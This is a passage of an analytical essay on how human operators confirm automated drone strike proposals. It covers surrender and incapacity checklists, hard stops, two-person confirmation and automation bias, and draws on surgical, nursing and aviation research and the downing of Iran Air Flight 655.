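The questions below are an illustration based on Article 41. They are not an existing military procedure, and nobody has tested them. The operator answers each with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

| Subject | Question | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Is there any sign that the person is giving up? | Raised or empty hands, a white cloth, a weapon on the ground |
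| Incapacity | Is there any sign that the person is unconscious, or too hurt or sick to defend himself? | Lying still, limp limbs, others carrying him |
| Capture | Do friendly forces already hold or control the person? | Guards, bound hands, people seated in a row |
| Hostility | Is the person fighting or trying to escape? | Firing, aiming, reaching for a weapon, running from guards |
| Recency | Is this view less than five seconds old? | Time stamp, frozen picture, a break in tracking |

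A "yes" on surrender, incapacity or capture blocks approval unless the person is also fighting or trying to escape. If the operator reports both, the software should return them to the video, because one of the answers is probably wrong. An unconscious man, for example, cannot be aiming a rifle. If the view is more than five seconds old, which is an arbitrary limit, the operator has to get a newer one and start again. A "no" on all three means only that the operator looked for these signs and saw none. It does not make the person a lawful target, since he may be a civilian.

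"Cannot tell" is the difficult answer on a checklist. Suppose a thermal camera shows a man lying beside a ditch after a firefight, with a rifle about a metre from his right hand. The machine labels him "armed combatant, 91%". He is mostly still, but his right arm moves twice. The video is two seconds old and nobody else is near him.

The man could be waving his arm or reaching for the rifle, so the operator answers "cannot tell" on surrender and on hostility. The man might be wounded or taking cover, so the operator also answers "cannot tell" on incapacity. He answers "no" on capture and "yes" on recency.

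If "cannot tell" blocks approval, the drone keeps tracking the man while the operator asks for another angle. If the new view shows him pressing his hand to his thigh, he is wounded, but the operator must still judge whether he is too badly hurt to defend himself. If it shows him pulling the rifle towards him, the hostility answer becomes "yes" and the block lifts.

If "cannot tell" does not block approval, the software finds no "yes" on surrender, incapacity or capture and unlocks the control, so the operator can approve immediately. The image and the answers are the same in both versions, so whether the man gets a second look depends on a rule that somebody wrote months earlier.

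### The price of blocking

Blocking an attack whenever the operator answers "cannot tell" would also stop many lawful attacks. The operator who examined 1,000 proposals carefully made 20 false approvals and 48 false refusals. Suppose this operator would have answered "cannot tell" at least once for 12 of the 20 protected people they approved attacks on, and for 90 of the roughly 900 lawful targets they approved. Blocking those attacks would cut false approvals to 8 but raise false refusals to 138.

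With these invented figures, d′ rises only from 1.9 to about 2.05, while c falls from 0.7 to about zero. Blocking therefore mostly makes the operator more cautious, and only slightly improves their ability to tell people apart. But many of the 90 lawful attacks would only be delayed, since a second camera angle may settle the doubt. A unit without a second camera would lose more of these attacks.

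Additional Protocol I does not settle which rule to use. It requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but has no matching presumption for surrender or incapacity. A commander could argue that an operator who looked properly and still could not tell has met the duties in Articles 41 and 57. That argument is much weaker if another camera was available and nobody asked for it.

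Blocking also gives the operator a reason to answer "no" dishonestly if "cannot tell" means a delay and impatience over the radio. The machine's label discourages "cannot tell" further, so the operator should at least answer before seeing it. Supervisors can add test targets so unclear that "cannot tell" is the right answer. An operator who confidently answers "no" to those is guessing or clicking without assessing the target.

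### Designing the questions

Pilots use checklists in two ways. In read-and-do, used mostly for emergencies, they read each item and then carry it out. In do-and-confirm, they set up the aircraft from memory and then run through the list to catch anything they missed. Degani and Wiener, who studied airline crews for NASA in the early 1990s, found that pilots who check a familiar item often see what they expect to see.

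Read-and-do seems better for strikes. An operator using do-and-confirm has already decided what the picture shows before reaching the questions, and will tend to give answers that fit that decision. There is some evidence that people in a crisis miss fewer steps when they read them than when they rely on memory. In a 2013 trial, Arriaga and colleagues ran 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, and the teams missed 6% of critical steps with checklists and 23% without them. But the trial did not compare the two checklist methods, and its steps were mostly known treatments, which are easier to list than a judgment about an image.

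Ticking a box is fast but gives no evidence that anyone looked at the video. Marking the person's hands on the video does, and it leaves a record that an investigator can compare with the image. If the operator has to mark both hands before answering "no" on surrender, they can only answer "yes" or "cannot tell" when a hand is hidden. Marking works less well for incapacity, because no single spot on the image shows that someone is able to fight.

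Preset answers are the worst option if they favour approval. In a 2003 online experiment on organ donation by Johnson and Goldstein, 82% of people agreed to be donors when consent was the default, but only 42% did when they had to opt in. If every question about surrender, capture and incapacity were preset to "no", a busy operator could approve a strike without answering any of them. Letting software fill in the answers is hardly better, because the operator would still be reviewing the software's assessment. Answers that start blank make the operator choose, and let a reviewer distinguish a skipped question from a considered "cannot tell".

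The checklist has to stay short. An operator who reviews five hundred proposals in a four-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each, and five questions at three seconds each would take about half of that. Having the operator mark the person's hands in the image would take longer. A unit that could not spare the time would have to reduce the number of proposals or stop using the checklist.

### What checklists did for surgery

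The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. The study compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

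Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no statistically significant change in death or complication rates after 101 Ontario hospitals adopted surgical checklists. They compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before adoption with about 106,000 in the three months after. Adjusted death rates fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complication rates fell from 3.86% to 3.82%.

The two studies' results may differ for several reasons. The eight hospitals had volunteered, trained their staff and knew that researchers were watching, while Ontario required hospitals to report their checklist use publicly. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. The Ontario study did not rule out a benefit, since its results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The eight-hospital study had no control group, so other changes at the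 hospitals could account for some of the improvement it found.

The surgeon Lucian Leape gave the explanation that matters most for strikes. He suggested in an accompanying editorial that many Ontario teams were probably not really using the checklist, whatever they reported. Pickering and colleagues (2013) saw how this happens when they watched 294 operations in English hospitals. Staff attempted the check before the first cut in 87% of the operations, but communicated all the required information in only about 55% of those checks.

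In a more rigorous trial, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. A 2018 review by Abbott and colleagues pooled studies of about 450,000 patients and found the odds of death about 25% lower with a checklist, but results varied widely and few of the studies were randomised.

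Surgical checklists probably help when teams use them properly, but the reason they help may not apply to strikes. In the eight-hospital study, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. Surgical teams could give the antibiotic once they remembered it, but a strike operator who remembers to look for signs of surrender still has to find them.

### Prompts that people stop reading

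A surgical team runs its checklist a few times a day, but a strike operator might run theirs hundreds of times. Computer security warnings appear at a rate closer to the operator's, and people get used to them very quickly. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Anderson and colleagues found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, but dropped less when the warning's appearance changed. In a later three-week field experiment by the same group, people also continued to heed changing warnings more than fixed ones.

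People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's, and past between 7% and 23% of warnings about malicious sites. The browsers differed in users and design, so the comparison can't isolate one cause, but it shows that high override rates are not inevitable.

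Changing the appearance of a strike checklist is riskier than changing that of a browser warning. If the order of the questions varies, an operator can't answer "no, no, no" by reflex, but a tired operator may put the right answer under the wrong question. It might be safer to vary which part of the image the operator has to mark. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found in 2014 that making people interact with the important text in a dialog, for example by typing it, helped them still notice it after many repetitions.

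Doctors face a similar stream of prompts when they prescribe drugs. Poly and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of these alerts and found override rates between 46% and 96%. Many of these overrides are sensible rather than perfunctory. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts for outpatients, and that roughly half of those overrides were appropriate. The alerts had flagged many drug combinations that were safe for the particular patient.

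A strike checklist has the same weakness, because most proposals are sound and its questions will usually not change the decision. Asking only when software detects a possible surrender would reduce the number of prompts, but it would leave out the people the software missed, who are the main reason for having the checklist. It is probably better to ask about every person and make the questions quick to answer in clear cases.

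### When a hard stop causes harm

Blocking on "cannot tell" is an example of a hard stop, an alert that the user cannot dismiss. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested something close to a hard stop in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. When a doctor ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause dangerous bleeding, the alert blocked the order and left few ways around the block.

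The alert worked as intended in 57% of cases, meaning that the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 14% under usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients who needed a drug immediately had clinically important delays, two in getting the antibiotic and two in getting warfarin. Blocking the order changed behaviour far more than ordinary alerts tend to, but it also delayed doctors who were right to order the drug.

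A 2018 review by Powers and colleagues found that hard stops in medical records often improved care, but also caused delays and led staff to work around them. In strike confirmation, a delay could harm soldiers who are under fire from the man on the screen. That risk is an argument for an override, such as letting a senior commander lift the block after viewing the same video and recording a reason. The override should take more effort than requesting another camera angle, or units will use it routinely.

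### When the picture has no answer

A checklist is a good way to remind operators what to check. An operator who would have checked only for a rifle will also look at the man's hands and posture and check how old the image is. Some signs of surrender, capture or incapacity will be visible to anyone who looks, and in those cases spending a few seconds on the questions could save a life.

Checklists cannot add detail to the image. A thermal camera registers heat, not colour, so a white cloth may look like any other cloth. The evidence on checklists is less encouraging in medical diagnosis, where people also have to interpret unclear signs, than in surgery. Zwaan and Staal (2020) reviewed diagnostic checklists and found mixed results. Lists of specific things to consider showed more promise than general advice on how to think.

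An honest "cannot tell" is useful to people other than the operator. If operators give that answer on incapacity for most of the people they see at night, the unit needs a better camera or needs to fly the drone lower. Until it makes one of those changes, it has little basis for using the system against individuals after dark.

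## Requiring two people to confirm

Two-person confirmation allows an attack only if two people approve it. An operator who has misread an image may keep misreading it however long they look, but a colleague might notice the mistake. The best-known two-person rule protects nuclear weapons, but it wasn't designed to prevent perfunctory approval.

### Preventing misuse and catching mistakes

The US military's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.

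Requiring two officers to confirm a launch protects against one who is disloyal, unstable or reckless. For the rule to work, the other officer only has to refuse to join a launch that nobody ordered. Neither officer's job includes judging whether an order is wise. In 1973, the Air Force pulled Major Harold Hering from missile training after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and it later discharged him.

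A strike system needs some protection of this kind too, since an operator with a grudge could deliberately approve an unlawful attack. But perfunctory approval usually comes from an authorised operator who means no harm. If two operators approve a strike without looking at the evidence, they still comply with a rule against unauthorised attacks. To catch mistakes, the second person must examine the evidence and reach a separate judgment, which is much harder to enforce than a second approval.

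### What a second operator could add

In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed attacks, 50 of them on protected people, a careful operator caught 60% of the 50 and left 20 false approvals. Suppose an equally good second operator reviews the same proposals, and either operator can stop an attack. If the second judges independently, they catch 60% of the 20 attacks the first missed, leaving 8 false approvals. If they catch only 20% of the 20, 16 remain.

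Requiring a second operator also raises the number of lawful targets wrongly refused, from 48 to about 93. Each operator wrongly refuses 5% of lawful targets, so the chance that at least one of two independent operators refuses a given lawful target is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

| Arrangement | False approvals | False refusals | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 20 | 48 | 1.9 |
| One operator, more cautious | 8 | 174 | 1.9 |
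| Two independent operators, either can refuse | 8 | 93 | 2.3 |
| Two operators, the second catching only 20% of what the first missed | 16 | 63 | 2.0 |
| Two independent operators, attack stops only if both refuse | 32 | 2 | 2.4 |

A single operator could also get down to 8 false approvals by being more cautious, but would then refuse about 174 lawful targets. So an independent second operator improves discrimination and doesn't just add caution. Most of the improvement disappears if the second operator tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. (The 63 false refusals assume that the second operator's wrongful refusals become rarer in the same proportion as the useful ones.)

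Letting either operator block an attack matters as much as adding the second operator. If an attack goes ahead unless both refuse, adding the second operator raises false approvals from 20 to 32. This arrangement also has the highest d′ in the table, so a unit that reported only d′ would miss the increase in false approvals.

Two independent operators would disagree about roughly 114 of the 1,000 proposals, 24 of which would be attacks on protected people. The unit could get another camera angle on all 114 before cancelling any, which would probably keep it from cancelling many of the lawful attacks.

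A second operator who sees the same image can't catch a mistake that the image doesn't show. Suppose that in 12 of the 20 false approvals, nothing in the image shows that the person is protected, perhaps because the white cloth is outside the crop. Even a perfect second operator would miss those 12.

The second operator could instead take half the queue. With five hundred proposals in a four-hour shift, two operators who both review everything have about 29 seconds per case, while two who split the queue have about 58. The fair comparison is therefore between two quick checks and one check that lasts twice as long. To match two independent operators, the extra half-minute would have to raise a single operator's catch rate from 60% to 84%, which seems a lot to expect from time alone. The best-known experiments on pairs do not include this comparison.

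### Pairs in a flight simulation

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. In a simple flight simulation, they followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button at certain points on a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong. The aid gave six wrong directives, such as reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not, and failed to announce six other events.

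On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive, and this made no difference.

Skitka also varied the training.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Permission to check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
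| Instruction that they must check them | 3.31 |
| Lesson on commission and omission errors, plus the instruction to check | 2.59 |

Only the lesson on the errors had a statistically significant effect. It cut commission errors by about a third, a good result for a short briefing, but these participants still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives. None of the training reduced omission errors, probably because nothing prompted participants to look for events the aid had missed.

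In each pair, however, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the display while working through 75 multiplication problems, and could correct a mistake only by speaking up, so the two people were not independent checks. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a busy assistant, but weaker evidence against using a second operator who has a separate screen and the power to stop the attack. A companion study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but did not compare them with pilots working alone.

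### Less effort when two people share a check

A second person can also make the first one less careful. In their 2016 paper *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 participants, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One task was to check an automated system's 144 diagnoses, opening two pieces of raw data for each. Half the participants did this alone. The others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result counted. Partners could not see each other's screens or talk.

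Participants working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner each checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Together, two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, which was not a statistically significant difference from 112. Cymek and colleagues conclude that a second person does not necessarily make monitoring safer.

That conclusion is fair, but the second person may still have helped. The share of diagnoses that nobody checked fell from 22% to 13%, and 36 participants are too few to rule out a real benefit. If both partners had worked independently and as thoroughly as the people working alone, together they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. By that estimate, the teams lost around half of the possible gain through reduced effort. The trend over time is more worrying, because a strike operator's shift lasts much longer than the eight minutes or so it took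 for the teams' lead to nearly vanish. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and those with a partner checked slightly less.

The automation in that study never failed, so the researchers could count checks but not missed errors. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) then reported two experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants who shared the check and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than individuals. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the teams outperformed individuals.

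Psychologists call the drop in effort social loafing. One explanation is that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect the result. One diligent person is often enough to check a machine, so each of two people may expect their own effort to matter less. If each strike operator's catch rate fell by a quarter, from 60% to 45%, two otherwise independent operators would leave about 15 false approvals instead of 8.

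Adding still more people could make confirmation less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied security forces at nuclear sites. If each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, two or three people still do better than one, but a large enough crew does worse than one person alone.

Individual feedback is a simple remedy and probably the most useful finding here. In a strike system, it would have to come mainly from test targets, and the software would have to store each operator's answer separately. But the students in Cymek's experiments expected feedback after one session, and the effect might fade over months of shifts if the feedback came late or had no consequences.

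### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have much longer experience with two-person checks, and many require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. Yet Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that there is too little evidence to say whether this reduces errors. They cite a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues that found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks.

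An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. The same proportional reduction, about 29%, would matter more in the strike example, where it would cut 20 false approvals to about 14. But giving the right pill mostly involves comparing labels and doses, so there is no strong reason to expect the same reduction when people judge ambiguous images.

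Hospitals use the term "double-checking" for different procedures. In an independent check, each nurse works out the dose alone and they compare results. In a "primed" check, one nurse announces the dose and the other confirms it, which is close to asking a second operator whether they agree that the man is armed. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers have often counted signatures without finding out which kind of check took place. The disappointing results are therefore fairly weak evidence about independent checks.

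Nurses also skip the check. Observers have found that nurses did the required double-check for between about half and nearly all doses. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in the double-check.

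Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems have made nurses more likely to carry out the check, although few studies have evaluated these measures and the results are inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping the requirement for higher-risk situations and providing the staff to meet it. A strike system could require two people to confirm attacks on individuals but not attacks on objects such as an unoccupied radar. But tying the requirement to the machine's confidence would have the same flaw as tying a dwell time to it.

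### What independence requires

Two operators are independent if knowing that one has made a mistake doesn't make it any more likely that the other has too. Perfect independence is impossible, because some images are hard for everyone. But designers can remove several causes of shared mistakes.

The easiest of these to remove is each operator's view of the other's answer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), recommends having a second person review critical decisions and names weapon systems among the uses. It distinguishes a sequential design, in which one person reviews the other's decision, from a parallel one, in which both judge at the same time without knowing each other's answer. It suggests the parallel design for fast, safety-critical work, and that design is the better choice for strikes.

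If a sequential design sends the second operator only the cases that the first has approved, the second operator can infer the first's answer even if the screen hides it. The software could mix in some refused cases, but reviewing them would use up part of the time that the sequential design saves. In a parallel design, each operator has a separate screen, and the software reveals the answers only after it has recorded both. Operators who sit side by side can still hear each other sigh or click quickly, so it may be better to put them in different rooms.

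Even if the operators can't see each other's answers, a label such as "armed combatant, 94%" on both screens can mislead them in the same way. In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka gave 40 of 80 students the automated aid and had the others do the same tasks without it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. But over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, compared with about 84 for the others.

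Each group had strengths that the other lacked, which suggests giving the label to one operator and withholding it from the other. The second operator would still know that the machine had proposed an attack, but not which details it had picked out. Giving the second operator a different camera angle or a longer stretch of video would help in a similar way. Nobody appears to have tested such a pair on strike decisions.

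Giving the two people different roles is less straightforward. A colleague assigned to argue against the strike will look at the evidence differently from an operator who has to decide. But if one operator checks the person and the other checks the weapon and the surroundings, each question gets only one check, and nobody backs up an operator who misses a surrender.

Both operators also need equal power to refuse, which is difficult in a hierarchy. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation, and a corporal may well hesitate to question a captain. Formal authority to refuse is not always enough. The EDPS describes Polish job centres where advisers could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

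A parallel design helps here, because the junior operator answers before learning what the senior one thinks. The system could also pair operators of similar rank at different sites without telling either who the other is. Overruling a refusal should take a commander as much effort as lifting a checklist block, or the junior operator's refusal may become a formality as well.

Test targets can show how well this works. Suppose each operator misses 40% of the protected people in a shared set of test cases. Two independent operators would both miss about 16%. If they both miss 32%, the second is catching only a fifth of what the first missed, as in the worse version of the example. Some of the overlap will come from images that are hard for anyone, so supervisors should compare regular partners with pairs who have never worked together. If the regular partners overlap more, they have probably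 started to rely on each other.

### Lawyers and commanders in strike cells

Armed forces already involve several people in many strikes. A US Air Force Reaper drone normally has a pilot, who fires the weapon, and a sensor operator, who controls the camera and guides the missile with a laser. A strike cell, the team that plans and approves strikes during an operation, may add intelligence analysts, a legal adviser and a commander authorized to approve the attack. These people bring different knowledge, but few of them make an independent second judgment about the person on the screen.

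The two members of a drone crew watch the same video and talk throughout the mission. The pilot is usually an officer and the sensor operator usually is not. The sensor operator can object, and a good pilot will listen, but the crew is more like Skitka's pilot and co-pilot than like two people who answer separately.

Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. An adviser can catch mistakes that a camera operator would not, such as a misunderstanding of the rules on medical staff. But the commander makes the decision, and the adviser may depend on someone else's description of the scene and answer only the legal question. A second person can lead to a false approval as well as prevent one. The Apache crew in Iraq had already noticed that the two men wanted to surrender, and the lawyer's answer removed the crew's doubt.

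Separate approval authorities, like the nuclear rule, mainly prevent unauthorized decisions. Rules of engagement often reserve certain attacks for a more senior commander, such as those in which planners expect more civilian deaths, so that a junior officer cannot approve them. Whether this also catches a misidentification depends on what information the commander receives. A commander who gets a summary saying that analysts have confirmed a combatant can weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, but has little chance of discovering that the person is a civilian carrying a shovel.

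A larger group can make the same mistake together. In August 2021, an American strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after military personnel followed one man's car for about eight hours. Several people were involved, and they had much more time than any proposed dwell time would give an operator, but they shared a mistaken belief about who was driving.

### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as using software to recognise faces in a crowd, which resembles target identification. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Either person can therefore stop the action by not confirming the match.

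The Act's explanatory text describes a much weaker requirement of independence than the word "separately" could support. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, both people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the person using the system, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record their separate checks. The rule doesn't forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer, so two colleagues could sit at one screen, click in turn and still produce a log that shows two separate checks.

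The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. It does not apply in these areas if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rule is not yet in force. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced in June that, as part of a package to simplify the Act, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including this rule, will apply from 2 December 2027.

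None of this binds armed forces, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says this is partly because international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. But the main treaty rules on targeting do not require a second person to confirm an attack. An army's own rules will therefore determine how many people must confirm a face match before it kills someone on that basis, whereas a shop will need two people to confirm a similar match before acting on it from 2027.

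The Act also names automation bias, requiring developers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that a lack of awareness is only part of the problem, since design and working conditions also cause the bias. Skitka's results partly support both sides, because the lesson on the two kinds of error reduced only one of them. An army that adopted the EU's rule for strikes would do well to include that lesson and to define "separately" in writing before anyone designs the screen.

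## Showing the evidence against the strike

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that support what one already believes, so two operators who believe that a car is carrying a bomb can watch it all day without changing their minds. This bias overlaps with automation bias when the belief comes from a machine's label, but an intelligence report or a colleague's remark can start it just as easily.

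One remedy is to present the operator with the case against the strike. A display can list the facts that do not fit the proposal, any missing information and the assumptions the proposal depends on. A colleague whose job is to object can raise the same points aloud.

### Why facts that fit are not enough

A man walks along the edge of a field with something long on his shoulder. This fits a farmer with a hoe almost as well as a fighter with a rifle. Suppose 90% of the fighters in the area and 80% of the farmers would look like this from the air. An operator who started at even odds should multiply them by 90/80, which raises the probability that the man is a fighter from 50% to only about 53%. An operator who asks only whether the picture fits a fighter will probably feel much surer than that.

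General advice to keep an open mind does little to correct this. In experiments that Lord, Lepper and Preston published in 1984, students with strong views on the death penalty read one study that supported their view and one that contradicted it. Telling them to be fair and unbiased had little effect on how they judged the studies. Asking them how they would have judged each study if it had come out the other way worked much better. The students were reading at a desk with no deadline, but the result is a reason to ask the operator specific questions, such as what they would expect to see if the man were a farmer.

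Making the contrary evidence available may not be enough either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the evidence that contradicts the machine, from a strong form, in which they know about it and follow the machine anyway. The paper describes a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75% of the pilots followed it, whereas only 25% of those using a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine. A list of contrary facts should help a pilot who never looked at the instruments, but it would do less for one who looked and still trusted the computer over them.

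### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The crew was therefore ready to interpret any approaching aircraft as an attacker.

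One sailor then picked up an automatic radio reply containing a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He never received that code again. One officer suggested the plane might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

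The most puzzling error concerned altitude. The ship's data tapes show the airliner climbing steadily past 12,000 feet. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the sailor tracking it began to report that it was descending, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. His own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. He later testified that he did so because he had no reason to doubt his people.

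A medical team that the Navy sent to the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit the events he expects. This is close to an extreme form of confirmation bias, and it is plausible here. The investigators also allowed that the sailor may simply have mixed up the numbers for range and altitude, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes.

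The reviewing commanders disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one report would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. The captain had weighed contrary evidence at least once. When his adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, he held off because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals.

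Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the inquiry had faulted the crew and cleared Aegis, the ship's combat system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Aegis as its example of harm from a bias *against* automation. Both accounts have some support, because the investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew could overlook its correct readings but had no correct identification to reject. The design also made the altitude easy to overlook, because the large screens that the captain watched could not show it in real time and he relied on others to read it from the smaller displays. Crowe recommended putting "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, where the captain could have read it at a glance.

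### The Navy's list of evidence

The investigators called for a study of stress in modern warships, and the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display that came out of it. Earlier analysis had found that when a captain and his tactical action officer assessed a situation, 87% of their information exchanges involved matching events to familiar patterns, and 12% involved building an explanation for events that fitted no pattern. Most of the display therefore supported quick recognition. For example, it plotted each aircraft's altitude over time and used an arrow to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

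One panel, "Basis for Assessment", was for the harder cases. For a given assessment of an aircraft, such as "threat" or "non-threat", it listed the evidence for, the evidence against, the missing information and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. Officers could also use it to see how well the same data supported a different assessment. The table uses the investigation to illustrate what such a panel might have shown for Flight 655 under the assessment "attacking F-14".

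| Part of the list | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | Took off from a shared military airfield, heading for the ship, no answer to warnings, one military transponder reply |
| Evidence against | Climbing, inside a civilian air route, no radar signals |
| Missing | Visual identification |
| Assumptions | The military reply came from this aircraft, and its pilot heard the warnings |

None of the contrary entries proves that the plane was an airliner. An attacker could use a civilian route, and an F-14 could fly with its radar off. The line listing the assumptions is arguably the most useful, because they show what to check. The sailor could have pointed his equipment at the aircraft itself and queried it again, which might have removed the main reason for calling it an F-14.

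For a strike on a person, the assumptions might be that he is carrying a rifle, that he is the same man the drone saw firing ten minutes ago, and that he is still able to fight. A label such as "armed combatant, 91%" hides all three. The assumption that he is the same man is easy to miss, because tracking software can switch from one person to another when they pass behind the same wall.

### Eight expert crews

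Morrison and colleagues tested the new display with eight expert Navy teams in a simulator. Each team ran four peacekeeping missions, two with the display beside its usual equipment and two without it. The missions involved many aircraft and ships in a short time, several of them with ambiguous intentions. The researchers then compared the teams' choices with those of independent experts.

| Measure | Result with the new display |
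|---|---|
| Critical aircraft and ships identified early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical aircraft and ships identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warning suspects or aiming fire-control radar at them | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of talk about the critical aircraft and ships | Slightly higher, not significant |

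These are good results for working officers under a heavy load, but none of them measures mistaken attacks. Acting in time against a real threat is equivalent to approving a lawful strike. A display could improve timely action without protecting airliners, for instance by making crews more inclined to see threats. The flat result for warnings and radar is some evidence against that explanation, though the experts disagreed about whether those actions were appropriate in such missions.

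The test also can't show whether the evidence list had any effect, because the researchers lacked the resources to measure the panels separately. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers mostly using the upper half of the display, which held the flight data and the planned responses. The officers rated the evidence list as substantially helpful when the data conflicted *and they had time*. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. These ratings carry some weight because they come from people who would have to use the list, but pilots and operators often like a tool that does not change their decisions.

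Later work did not separate the panels either. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams on ordinary equipment with eight that had both the display and several hours of training. Even a large difference between those groups could have come from the training alone. Five teams had used the display without training in 1998, but the researchers ran them to refine the procedure. *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) examined how usable the system was, not whether it prevents wrongful attacks.

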